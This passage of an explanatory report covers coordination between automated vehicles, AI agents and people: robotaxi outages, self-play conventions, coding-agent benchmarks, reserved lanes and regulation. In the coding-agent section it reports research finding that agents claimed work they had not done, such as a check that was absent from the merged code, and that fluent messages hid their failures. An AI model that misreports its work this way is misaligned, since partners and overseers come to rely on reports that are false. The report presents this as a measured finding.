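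Marking districts is probably the more important of the two. In the 1,000-car example, the company would need 80 extra staff to handle six questions per car per hour. If the cars received notice of the power cut and each sent only one question an hour, about 17 staff could answer them all, fewer than the 20 already on duty. But more cars would then cross dark junctions without a human check. Waymo's 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage, though the crossings do not show how often a car that requested confirmation would have made a mistake without it.

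Waymo also told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its ability to bring in extra staff during a major incident, trained its hotline staff further, and begun sorting problems by urgency. It did not say how many people it had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, which would have helped in the Chinatown case, but Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

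Waymo has dealt with floods and freeways by keeping its cars away from them. After several cars drove into floodwater, it recalled 3,791 vehicles in the spring, according to NHTSA (2026), and restricted service in severe weather. This is a sound way to run a Level 4 system, which only has to drive under stated conditions. It works less well when conditions change during a trip, as they did in San Francisco when the power failed with hundreds of cars already on the streets.

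An earthquake would be a harder test than the power cut. It could damage roads, overload the phone networks that link the cars to their remote staff, and send out many more ambulances at once. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. San Francisco's agencies have asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to test them in joint exercises. For example, a company could have several hundred parked cars request help within a few minutes while dispatchers call the hotline, and measure how long each car and dispatcher waits.

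## Do AI agents trained with other machines fail with people in the same way?

Agents that learn a task only alongside other machines often do badly with people, because they come to depend on habits that only their training partners share. This dependence can develop without anyone intending it, unlike a half-second gap, which an engineer chooses deliberately. Language models don't start with private habits of this kind because they learn from human writing, but they often coordinate poorly even with copies of themselves.

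### How self-play creates conventions

In self-play, an agent learns by acting with or against copies of itself. It tries different actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. Self-play needs no human players, so an agent can practise millions of times. In a cooperative task, though, the partner is learning at the same time, and the two can settle on any arrangement that happens to work for both.

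Such an arrangement is a convention, like driving on the left or on the right. There are several workable ways to coordinate, but everyone has to use the same one.

Suppose two cooks each have to choose soup or salad without talking. They score 1 if they choose the same dish and 0 if they don't:

| | Partner makes soup | Partner makes salad |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes soup | 1 | 0 |
| Agent makes salad | 0 | 1 |

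If the partner makes soup with probability *q*, soup scores *q* on average and salad scores 1 − *q*, so soup is the better choice when *q* is above 0.5. Two untrained agents start near 0.5. If soup happens to succeed a little more often in the early rounds, both agents make it more often, which raises its average score further. Eventually they always make soup and score 100%.

Another pair might settle on salad just as accidentally. If half of all newcomers make soup and half make salad, the soup agent scores only 50% with them, despite its perfect score in training. If the cooks also have to agree on who carries the plate and which of two counters it goes on, a newcomer who makes each choice at random matches the agent on all three only 12.5% of the time.

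A person can watch the agent and adapt by switching to soup, so an agent with a rigid convention may do well with someone it works with every day. It may still fail in brief encounters, such as most encounters between drivers.

### The first tests with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The agents did well with copies of themselves and worse with people. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, explain that each agent had adapted to a partner about as skilled as itself and had never trained with one that hesitated or made mistakes.

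Carroll and colleagues then recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and used that model as the partner for a new agent. The new agent had to learn to allow for human delays and errors, and it worked better with people.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed Other-Play, a method for avoiding arbitrary conventions without human data. It randomly swaps the labels of interchangeable options during training. Suppose the cooks can also make stew, which scores only 0.9 when both choose it. Soup and salad are interchangeable, so Other-Play sometimes swaps them for one of the partners. If an agent always makes soup, its partner now makes salad half the time, and the agent scores 0.5 on average. Stew isn't interchangeable with either dish, so it still scores 0.9. The agent therefore learns to make stew, as will any other agent trained with the same method.

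The agent gives up a tenth of the best possible score so that it can work with strangers. But the designer has to know which options are interchangeable, and even then a person might favor one of them, for example by choosing soup because it comes first on the menu.

### From 100% with partners to 18.75% with strangers

Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, measured how much worse jointly trained agents perform with unfamiliar partners. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks work on opposite sides of a divided kitchen and can make any of three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from both sides, and the cooks cannot send messages. Agents that had learned together succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners and in 18.75% with unfamiliar partners, which were other AI agents rather than people.

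Choosing different salads does not seem to explain the whole drop. The researchers compared nine agents from separate training runs. If three agents had settled on each salad, each agent would match two of the other eight, or 25%, and any other split would give a higher average. Success below 25% suggests that some pairs failed even though both agents were making the same salad. Biswas and colleagues found such pairs, which suggests that the agents had other habits their partners did not share, perhaps in timing or in where the cooks stood.

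Their remedy is to train agents in layers. They begin with simple hand-written cooks that each make one salad and ignore their partner. A second set of agents trains with these fixed cooks and learns to wait, see which salad the partner is making, and join in. The final agent then trains with these followers, whose behaviour is now fixed too. Since its partners wait, the final agent learns to start first, which it did in 79.6% of episodes.

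Two agents can't invent a private signal together if one is frozen while the other learns. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such signal can emerge if the hand-written cooks have none and each new agent learns the best response to fixed partners. When they used layered training on six agent designs, success fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 81.25 points for joint training. The comparison probably favours layered training, because its agents met strangers that had learned to adapt, while the jointly trained agents met strangers with their own conventions.

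The team then asked 25 people to play ten episodes with the layered agent and ten with PACE, an earlier kind of agent that learns to identify which of several fixed partners it has. Pairs delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with the layered agent and 52.0% with PACE. The agents had scored 82% and 56% with simulated partners that adapt, so in this kitchen the simulation predicted the human results well. The study did not include the jointly trained agents, so nobody knows whether they would also fall to about 19% with people, who may adapt to them better than another machine would.

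### Varied partners and partners with human limits

A common way to prepare an agent to work with people is to train it with many different partners. In one widely used method, published by Strouse and colleagues in 2021, the partners include earlier versions of self-play agents, so the agent trains with both unskilled and skilled partners. This requires no human data, but developers have to train a population of agents to produce one. The partners may also differ in ways that people don't.

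Simmons and colleagues instead gave simulated partners some human limits. These partners took 140–190 milliseconds on average to perceive something and act on it, needed a short recovery after each action, and could not detect small changes in speed or angle. The two players had to land a spacecraft, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

In a small pilot study, 20 people pressed the side-thruster keys an average of 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for agents with human limits and 6.12 for unrestricted agents. The limited agents also resembled people more closely than the unrestricted agents did on 15 of 22 measures of play, but they corrected a tilting craft in 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

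The researchers trained new agents with 45 of these limited partners and compared them with agents trained by other methods. When they tested agents with partners from an unfamiliar method, the average score fell from 280 to 233 for agents trained with earlier versions of self-play agents, and rose from 203 to 267 for agents trained with limited partners. The rise was mostly because limited partners are the hardest to work with. The two kinds of agent did about equally well with the same unfamiliar partners. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people, which will be a better test of whether human-like limits help.

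Jointly trained agents did far better in the spacecraft task than in the kitchen task. Across all four groups of partners, they scored only 7–10% less than the agents from the other methods. This is probably because there are few equally good ways to land, so two pairs that learn separately fly in much the same way. Private conventions are a danger mainly in tasks with several equally good solutions, such as deciding who goes first through a narrow gap.

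Training on recordings of people is the most direct remedy, but the recordings are expensive to collect, and agents trained on them struggle in new situations (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026, *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*). The recordings can also go out of date if people's habits change, as turn-taking changed with automatic steering in the robot-car experiment.

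### Teaching an agent who goes first

Another approach is to work out the unwritten rules that people follow and give them to the agent directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 rounds of a game in which one person controls a car, another controls a pedestrian, and both want to cross the same point first. Players gain 50 points for passing first, lose points for changing speed, and lose many points in a collision.

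Five language models then took over from one of the players at 6,924 recorded moments. Three raised the estimated chance of a collision and passed first no more often than people did. A fourth passed first more often but also raised the risk, and the fifth was safer than people but too hesitant. Telling the models to think about the other player's intentions did not significantly help. Telling them to avoid risk reduced collisions but made them give way too much.

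By comparing good and bad rounds between people, Yang and colleagues identified three features of successful coordination:

- **Predictability.** Both players can tell early on who will go first. The researchers measured this by the entropy of the likely outcomes, which is low when one outcome is much more likely than the others. With two outcomes, a 50–50 chance has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 chance about 0.47.
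- **Matching attitudes.** One player presses ahead and the other gives way. The researchers scored each player's attitude from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic). In good rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
- **Awareness of advantage.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

When the researchers added these principles to the instructions, three of the models had a lower estimated collision risk than people and still passed first as often. The team then built smaller models that could react in real time and had them play live with people, a test that matters more than the earlier one with recorded players. The model with the norms scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of people.

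If developers follow the third principle and copy human norms, somebody has to decide which ones are worth keeping. In this game, the pedestrian lost 150 points in a collision and the driver only 100, and the car tended to go first even when neither had a better start. A driverless car that learned this norm would take priority partly because the pedestrian had more to lose. That might make crossings smoother, but a city that wants drivers to stop for pedestrians should not want its driverless cars to learn it.

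### Coding agents that fail with their own copies

If AI agents had trouble coordinating only with people, two identical agents should work well together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents added different features to the same software. They worked on separate copies of the code but could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

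Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of coding tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing the work of both. Sending each other messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. They could agree on where each would work and still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do.

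Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had said it would. For example, one agent reported adding a check, and its partner relied on this, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

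A person working with such an agent could have the same trouble. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, said he had expected a shared language to help the agents coordinate more closely. Instead, their fluent messages often hid their failures. A human colleague who reads a confident report of finished work may not check it either, though CooperBench did not test people.

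More recent models have narrowed the gap. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, give results for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. They also judged 183 of the tasks unfair, mostly because the hidden tests required something that the instructions did not mention, and recalculated the results without them:

| How GPT-5.5 agents worked | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks judged fair |
|---|---|---|
| One agent did both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
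| Two equal agents took one each | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead agent directed another | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two agents working as equals still did worse than one, but only by 5–7 percentage points, and a team with a leader did better than either. Some of the improvement may come from better tools for sharing code rather than better models. The gap also depends on the model. On 47 tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded 26 times, while two working as equals succeeded only 13 times.

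Du and colleagues' system, Relic, lets agents propose working rules after repeated problems, and software then enforces the rules they adopt. One rule blocked changes to shared parts of the code until a reviewer had seen up-to-date test results. With Relic, pairs of Opus 4.6 agents succeeded on 28 of the 47 tasks. In a separate test with new agents, the success rate was 25.4% without inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. Relic also uses more computing. In the main experiment, teams with the rules processed about 70% more text than similar teams without them.

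Adding agents can make coordination harder. On 46 of the CooperBench tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of simulated robots, the drop was much smaller, from 48.8% to 43.1%. But teams help some models. In *TeamBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working in a team with separate roles, while the stronger Opus 4.7 gained only about 2.

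### Too many conventions instead of one

Language models have learned many human conventions, but they can fail because they do not check which one their partner is using. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, mostly from 2025, by having pairs guide a marker through a maze. Each model saw only half the squares, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves of the map.

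In one case, two copies of Grok 3 got lost because one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. Neither copy noticed the mismatch at first because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. People commonly use both orders. A self-play agent would more likely have settled on one and never considered the other.

A clear opening message prevented many of these errors. OpenAI's o3 typically began by stating its coordinate system and listing every square it could see. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style when it wrote second. People usually write the first message to an AI system, so a vague request could have a similar effect. A model would probably do better if it began by confirming what the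 person meant.

Biswas and colleagues also tried GPT-6.1 in their kitchen, without any training for the task. It succeeded every time with partners that always made the same dish, and 89% of the time with partners that adapted and could make anything. In a larger kitchen, where each partner could make only two of six dishes, it succeeded 33% of the time and the layered agent 77%. The layered agent had learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how its partner responded. GPT-6.1's success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth, so it could learn what the partner could do, but slowly.

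### How far the parallel with traffic holds

A jointly trained kitchen agent is an end-state design because it works perfectly once all its partners are suitable. In line with the theory of the second best, making machines better at working with one another can make them worse at working with everyone else.

The kitchen results suggest roughly when each kind of training works better. Suppose a jointly trained agent succeeds 100% of the time with compatible partners and 18.75% of the time with others, while a layered agent succeeds 82% of the time with everyone. The jointly trained agent does better only when more than about 78% of its partners are compatible. The layered agent would therefore be the better choice for most of a transition, much like the cautious car in the encounter model.

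Even if machines replaced every person, some partners might still be incompatible. If five companies of equal size each trained agents with their own conventions, only 20% of an agent's partners would share its conventions at full automation, and its average success rate would be 35%. Cars could have the same problem if their makers used incompatible radio messages. This kind of end state needs a common standard as well as a high share of automated partners.

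Traffic law supplies many of the conventions drivers need, such as which side to drive on and when to stop. An agent trained by self-play has to invent its own unless the designer builds them in. The risk that it learns conventions human drivers don't share is therefore greatest where the law leaves room for negotiation, as when two cars meet in a narrow street.

The coding agents fit the parallel less well because they fail even with copies of themselves. A workplace staffed only by these agents would have the same trouble, just as the adaptive cruise control amplified braking even when every following car had it. The agents' fault is closer to an ordinary defect, and the newer results suggest that better models, a clear leader and enforced rules can reduce it.

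Language models could still develop private conventions if developers trained them for long enough on tasks with other models and rewarded only the joint result. Two agents might settle on abbreviations or unstated assumptions that save them time but mislead a person who joins later. The models in these studies began with human language, and none of the experiments tested how much of that shared language would remain after such training.

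## Should society separate, hurry or limit automated systems during the mixed period?

If automated cars are as safe around people as Waymo's have been so far, there is little safety reason to separate them or limit their numbers. Separation and limits make more sense for cars designed for the end state, such as one that always keeps a half-second gap. Governments often can't tell in advance which kind of car a company has built, so many grant permission in stages and watch what happens.

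### When separation reduces crashes

In the encounter model, keeping the two kinds of vehicle apart replaces every two mixed encounters with one between human drivers and one between automated cars. Total risk with mixing, minus total risk with complete separation, is

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*m* − *h* − *a*)

Separation therefore reduces crashes only if *m*, the risk of a mixed encounter, is higher than the average of *h* and *a*. For the end-state design with *m* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.1, that average is 0.55, so separation greatly reduces crashes. For cars like Waymo's, with *m* at about 0.18, separation would increase crashes because human drivers would encounter each other instead of the safer automated cars. If half of all vehicles were automated and *a* were 0.1, separation would cause about 50% more crashes than mixing.

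Reserved lanes are therefore mainly useful for cars that follow one another closely. A lane without human drivers gives these cars the conditions they were designed for, years before the rest of the road does.

### The share at which a reserved lane pays

A reserved lane takes space from everyone else. Suppose the government reserves one of a motorway's four lanes in each direction for radio-linked cars and requires them to use it. With the time gaps from the earlier example, a lane carries about 2,300 cars an hour if all the drivers are human and about 4,700 if all the cars are linked.

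| Share of linked cars | Cars per hour, no reserved lane | Cars per hour, one lane reserved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,240 | 7,660 | −17% |
| 20% | 9,380 | 8,620 | −8% |
| 30% | 9,630 | 9,850 | +2% |
| 40% | 10,010 | 11,490 | +15% |
| 50% | 10,540 | 9,390 | −11% |
| 70% | 12,260 | 6,710 | −45% |

Reserving one of four lanes for linked cars increases capacity only when those cars make up between about 28% and 46% of traffic. At 10%, the reserved lane is nearly empty while the other nine-tenths of traffic has to fit into three lanes, and at 50% the reserved lane is overfull. If owners replaced 5% of all cars each year with linked ones, the fleet would pass through the useful range in less than six years. Razmi Rad, in *Propositions*, argues that planners should reconsider reserved lanes because their useful life is short and they bring safety risks of their own.

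Published simulations give a similar range for motorways. *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* (Chakraborty, Rey and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Talebpour and others of two roads in Chicago. A reserved lane improved traffic once the automated share passed 30% on a four-lane road and 50% on a two-lane road. The lane worked best when automated cars could also use the other lanes. *Network-wide safety impacts of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles* (Sha, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of the motorway between Washington and Baltimore, where reserving one of four lanes helped until the automated share reached 30–50% and then made traffic considerably worse.

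Whether to reserve lanes for automated vehicles on city streets depends on how heavy the traffic is. *Impact and Implementation of Reserved Lanes for Automated Driving* (2020) recommends a first reserved lane when automated vehicles make up 10% of light traffic, but in heavy traffic it recommends none below 60%. This is awkward for cities, which usually want reserved lanes because traffic is heavy.

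A toll can fill a lane that would otherwise be half empty. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024) found that one tolling scheme did better than exclusive lanes at nearly every share of automated vehicles, though the schemes differed little once that share passed 70%. Chakraborty and colleagues found that reserving as many lanes as possible did not necessarily give the shortest total travel time.

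There is less evidence on safety than on traffic flow. Sha and colleagues simulated reserved lanes on roads around Manchester as part of the Levitate project. With a reserved lane, conflicts fell by 53–58% when a high share of vehicles was automated, but the lane might bring no advantage when the share was about 20%. Much of the reduction probably came from the automated cars rather than the lane, because Levitate's crash estimates fell as the automated share rose in every layout tested, and only one layout with a reserved lane did better than the same road without one. Sha and colleagues also cite a more favourable simulation of a Florida expressway, in which groups of linked cars were safer when confined to special lanes than when they could form anywhere.

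### Danger at the entrances and exits

If the fastest lane is reserved for automated cars, they have to cross all the other lanes to reach it and again to leave, because it is usually the lane farthest from the slip road. *Design and operation of dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2020) reports that these lane changes can send waves of braking through traffic near entrances and exits.

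Suppose traffic in the reserved lane moves at 30 metres per second and traffic in the next lane at 15. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 seconds and about 170 metres to slow to the speed of the next lane. If it brakes in the reserved lane, the closely spaced cars behind it must brake too. If it changes lanes first, it joins human drivers at twice their speed.

Engineers who designed automated highways in the 1990s added a transition lane, where cars could change speed and pass control between driver and machine. With an automated lane and at least two ordinary lanes, the road then needs four lanes in each direction, which many motorways don't have. The designers also considered separate bridges and tunnels for automated cars, but these were expensive and risky in earthquakes.

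Human drivers beside a reserved lane may also copy how the automated cars in it drive. Sha and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 51 people drove on a three-lane motorway. The participants drove much as usual when automated cars were scattered through the traffic, but followed more closely in the lane next to a reserved one. In another simulator study, drivers left shorter gaps beside a reserved lane that cars could enter anywhere than beside one with fixed entry points. Fixed entry points seem to reduce copying, but they concentrate lane changes in a few places. The U.S. Department of Transportation advises planners to use the speed difference between the lanes to decide whether a barrier is warranted.

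Changing Lanes also suggests reserving lanes only at certain hours, or closing whole districts to human drivers. A closed district would avoid high-speed merging, but it would still have pedestrians, cyclists and emergency crews. Level 3 cars leaving the district might also all hand control back to their drivers at the boundary.

### Hurrying, and Sweden's change in 1967

Sweden allowed no mixed period when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, the side already used in neighbouring Norway and Finland. On Sunday 3 September 1967, the government banned most traffic for several hours overnight. At 4:50 a.m. the remaining vehicles stopped, crossed carefully to the right-hand side, and waited there until 5:00.

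A gradual change would have made no sense, since drivers following different rules would have met head-on. In the encounter model, *m* would have been enormous. The parliament had approved the change four years earlier, which gave workers time to put up new signs and keep them covered until the night of the change. Bus companies had to buy or convert thousands of buses so that passengers could get off on the right.

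Crashes fell at first. On the Monday after the change, police recorded 125 traffic accidents, slightly fewer than on an ordinary Monday. Road deaths dropped from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967 but were close to their old level within two years. Drivers were probably more careful while the rule was unfamiliar, and temporary speed limits also helped. A city that opened a district full of automated cars might see a similar dip, so it should not judge the scheme by its first few months.

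When Sweden switched to driving on the right, it changed a convention, and most of its cars already had the steering wheel on the left, the better side for it. To automate its fleet overnight, a country would have to replace the cars. The United States has about 270 million vehicles and buys roughly 16 million new ones a year, so replacing the fleet would take about 17 years even if every new vehicle were automated from tomorrow.

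Software settings, however, can change overnight. Manufacturers could sell linked cars with the half-second gap switched off, and a regulator could turn it on once every car on a motorway had the equipment. Like the covered signs, the feature would be installed in advance but inactive until then.

Changing Lanes proposes a more modest kind of hurry, in which a city raises the automated share in a chosen area from 30% to 70% within a few years, and suggests Singapore as a suitable place. At a replacement rate of 5% a year, that step would take more than 16 years. Doing it in three would require owners to give up about a quarter of the remaining human-driven cars every year. The government would have to pay them or ban their cars, and people who could not afford an automated car would lose the most. Robotaxis could raise the share faster in a small district because each one travels several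 times as far as a private car.

In the encounter model, a faster transition causes fewer extra crashes if *m* and *a* stay the same. Suppose the automated share rises steadily from 0% to 100%, with *m* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.1. If this takes 30 years, the extra crashes before total risk falls below its starting level equal about 1.4 years of crashes at the starting rate. If it takes 5 years, they equal about 12 weeks. But a rushed programme leaves less time to find faults. If haste doubled *m* to 3, the 5-year transition would cause extra crashes equal to 2.2 years at the starting rate, more than the 30-year transition with *m* = 1.5.

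If *m* is below *h*, as Waymo's record suggests, there is no dangerous period to hurry through. Faster adoption would still save people sooner, as long as the cars stayed as safe as they became more common.

### What a cap can and cannot do

The remaining option in Changing Lanes is to keep the automated share below 50% with permits, fees or operating restrictions. In the encounter model, this is a poor way to reduce crashes. With *m* = 1.5, a 20% cap would hold total risk 12% above its starting level while it lasted, only slightly below the 13% peak it was meant to avoid. With *m* = 0.6, the same cap would keep total risk at 84% of its starting level, whereas a 50% share would lower it to 58%. A cap is more useful as a temporary measure to give engineers time to make the cars safer around people.

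A cap on fleet size can also limit the damage when many cars fail at once. Washington, DC considered a bill with such a cap in 2026. *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the revised version, which allowed 200 vehicles per company and 800 in the whole city. If one company's software or remote assistance failed, at most 200 cars would get stuck. By comparison, a single company had 829 cars in the area affected by San Francisco's power cut.

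At Waymo's usual mileage, 800 cars would drive about 40 million miles a year, or roughly 1% of the District's traffic. That is far below the middle shares that Changing Lanes warns about. The original bill let the city's transport department raise a company's limit after reviewing its plans, but the revision removed this power, so any increase would have needed a new law. A fixed limit is a crude safety rule because it stays the same whether or not the cars turn out to be safe.

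The revision made the charges much lower:

| Charge | Original bill | Revised bill |
|---|---|---|
| Application | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Fee per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Mileage fee for a car driving 50,000 miles a year | $7,500 | $3,750 |

According to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*, the original permit lasted three years. Spread over 200 cars, the fee would have been $10,000 per car per year. A large company could afford that more easily than a small one, so the fee might have left the city with a single operator, which would make a failure across the whole fleet more likely.

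Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports that the mileage fee was meant to deter empty cars from circling. But it applied to every mile, including those with a rider. A charge on empty miles alone would fit that purpose better.

A council committee rejected the bill on 12 November 2026 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). If the 800 cars had matched Waymo's safety record elsewhere and replaced trips that people now drive, they would have prevented about 50 injury crashes a year, even after accounting for the miles they drive without passengers. The estimate would be lower if many riders had switched from buses or the metro.

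Some proposals would limit robotaxis' share of rides. eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* describes a New Jersey proposal, not part of the pending bill, that would reserve 85% of rides for human drivers for three years. Axios notes that Uber is lobbying for laws that require mixed networks of robotaxis and human drivers, which would suit its business, and that unions oppose robotaxis because they fear job losses. Protecting jobs may be a good reason for a cap, but a city should not expect a cap adopted for that reason to make its streets safer.

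Fees can also reward good driving. Joe-Wong (2023), in *How self-driving cars and human-driven cars could share the road*, suggests toll exemptions and parking discounts to encourage automated cars to take routes that help everyone. In simulations, such cooperation improved traffic when automated cars made up 20–50% of vehicles. A government could use similar incentives to reward cars that smooth traffic waves, since their owners otherwise get little of the benefit.

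### The debate in Congress

Changing Lanes writes that Congress is debating a cap on robotaxi numbers with a per-mile fee, but this seems to describe the DC council's bill. The federal debate has mostly been about allowing more vehicles. Gear Crushers' *Congress moves to fast track self driving cars without steering wheels* explains that NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year from safety standards written for cars with human drivers. One House proposal would raise that limit to as many as 90,000. The new fee in the House's transport bill is on electric vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Draft Surface Transportation Measure Unveiled by House Panel* (2026).

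That transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, passed its committee by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 and includes national rules for automated commercial vehicles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether Congress would also agree on rules for other automated vehicles.

CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a proposed requirement to cap the number of vehicles that one remote assistant may handle, which would address a failure that has already happened. The right cap depends on demand on the worst day. In the earlier example of a fleet in a power cut, one assistant for every 50 cars was plenty on a normal day, but the company needed one for every 10 when the traffic lights failed. A law that set the ratio from average demand would not have prevented the queue.

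### Permission in stages

With staged permission, a company starts in a small area or under easy conditions, reports the results, and gets wider permission if they are good. The regulator can suspend or withdraw permission at any point. California used this power very precisely in November 2026, when it banned Waymo from its freeways but let it continue on other streets.

Governments divide up the stages differently:

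- **United States.** The federal government regulates vehicles, while states and cities regulate who may drive and where. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Zoox, which Amazon owns, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026. Bode, writing for the website Techdirt that September, reports that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for putting its Cybercab on the road in Austin without going through the exemption process.
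- **United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Ministers planned to bring the Act fully into force in late 2027, with permits for pilot services before then.
- **European Union and United Nations.** The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles limited approval to small series, at most 1,500 cars of one type a year. A UN regulation covers Level 3 driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and later up to 130.
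- **China.** National and city authorities license trials road by road. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, one for traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres an hour in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 in Beijing, both only on specified roads.

These conditions mostly concern the place, speed and type of road, but they could also include the share of traffic that is automated. For example, a permit might expire when automated cars reached 5% of local traffic, and the company could renew it only after showing that its crash rate had not risen. This would be sensible because almost all the crash evidence comes from streets where automated cars are rare.

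Early stages usually provide too few miles to measure safety by counting crashes. The DC bill would have required 75,000 driverless miles in the city before a company could apply for a commercial permit. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, which works out to 0.3 crashes over that distance. Cars that crashed three times as often would still have a 40% chance of finishing the test without such a crash. A company would need about 740,000 miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than human drivers. The shorter test could still show whether the cars respond correctly to local signs and get out of the way of ambulances.

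Staged permission also fails if the regulator can't measure how often cars crash. IIHS points out that US companies must report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a person was at the wheel. Harkey, its president, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Ten crashes could mean a very safe fleet or a very dangerous one, depending on how far it drove, so a regulator without mileage data can't tell which permits to extend.

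The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would replace the current reporting order with a national crash repository. It would also require companies to make a safety case, a structured argument that their vehicles are safe enough. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the bill would stop state and local transport agencies from requiring crash reports that the repository already covers. Companies would avoid duplicate paperwork, but if the national data were poor, cities would find it harder to collect better data. Two earlier versions of the bill, in 2017 and 2021, did not become law.

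Regulators also need rules about behaviour, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is drafting requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a bill from Congressman Kevin Mullin would set standard procedures for automated vehicles that encounter emergency crews.

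The main drawback of staged permission is delay. Rogers estimated that paid service in DC would probably not have started before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill in 2026. If the cars are much safer than human drivers, the delay leads to injuries that the cars would have prevented.

### Planning for a permanent mixture

Andrew Miller of Changing Lanes expects the mixed period to outlast all of these strategies. He warns that governments will build "brittle systems" if they treat the mixture as temporary. For example, a city that removed its traffic lights because it expected full automation would be stuck if 10% of drivers kept their cars.

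Miller compares the roads with electricity grids, which combine coal, gas, wind and solar power, and with railways that run diesel and electric trains. These mixtures last because their parts already coordinate through common rules, which weakens the comparison. Diesel and electric trains, for example, obey the same signals, so neither driver has to guess what the other will do.

Horses shared city streets with cars for decades and then almost disappeared, so a long mixed period can end. But pedestrians remained, and cities are still adapting streets for them after planners rebuilt those streets mainly for cars.

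Planning for a permanent mixture seems the safer choice. If a city removes its traffic lights and the end state never arrives, people may die at its junctions, whereas keeping the lights would at worst waste some money and road capacity until the city removed them. Planning this way does give up the efficiency that very short gaps between vehicles and junctions without lights would have brought.

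### What protected niches teach a technology

Research on how technologies replace one another helps explain why governments keep returning to special lanes, districts and permits. In a 2002 study of the change from sailing ships to steamships, Frank Geels distinguished the established system, which he called a regime, from niches, which are small markets where a new technology's strengths matter more than its faults. The regime for cars includes roads, driving licences, insurance, repair shops and people's habits as well as the vehicles, all suited to human drivers. A new technology usually can't compete with all of that at once, so it first develops in a niche.

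Early steamships burned so much coal that they had little room for cargo, but they were useful on rivers and in harbours, where they could move without wind. The British government also paid for them to carry mail across the ocean because it valued a regular schedule. Many ships carried both sails and engines for decades. Robotaxis have also moved from one niche to the next. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

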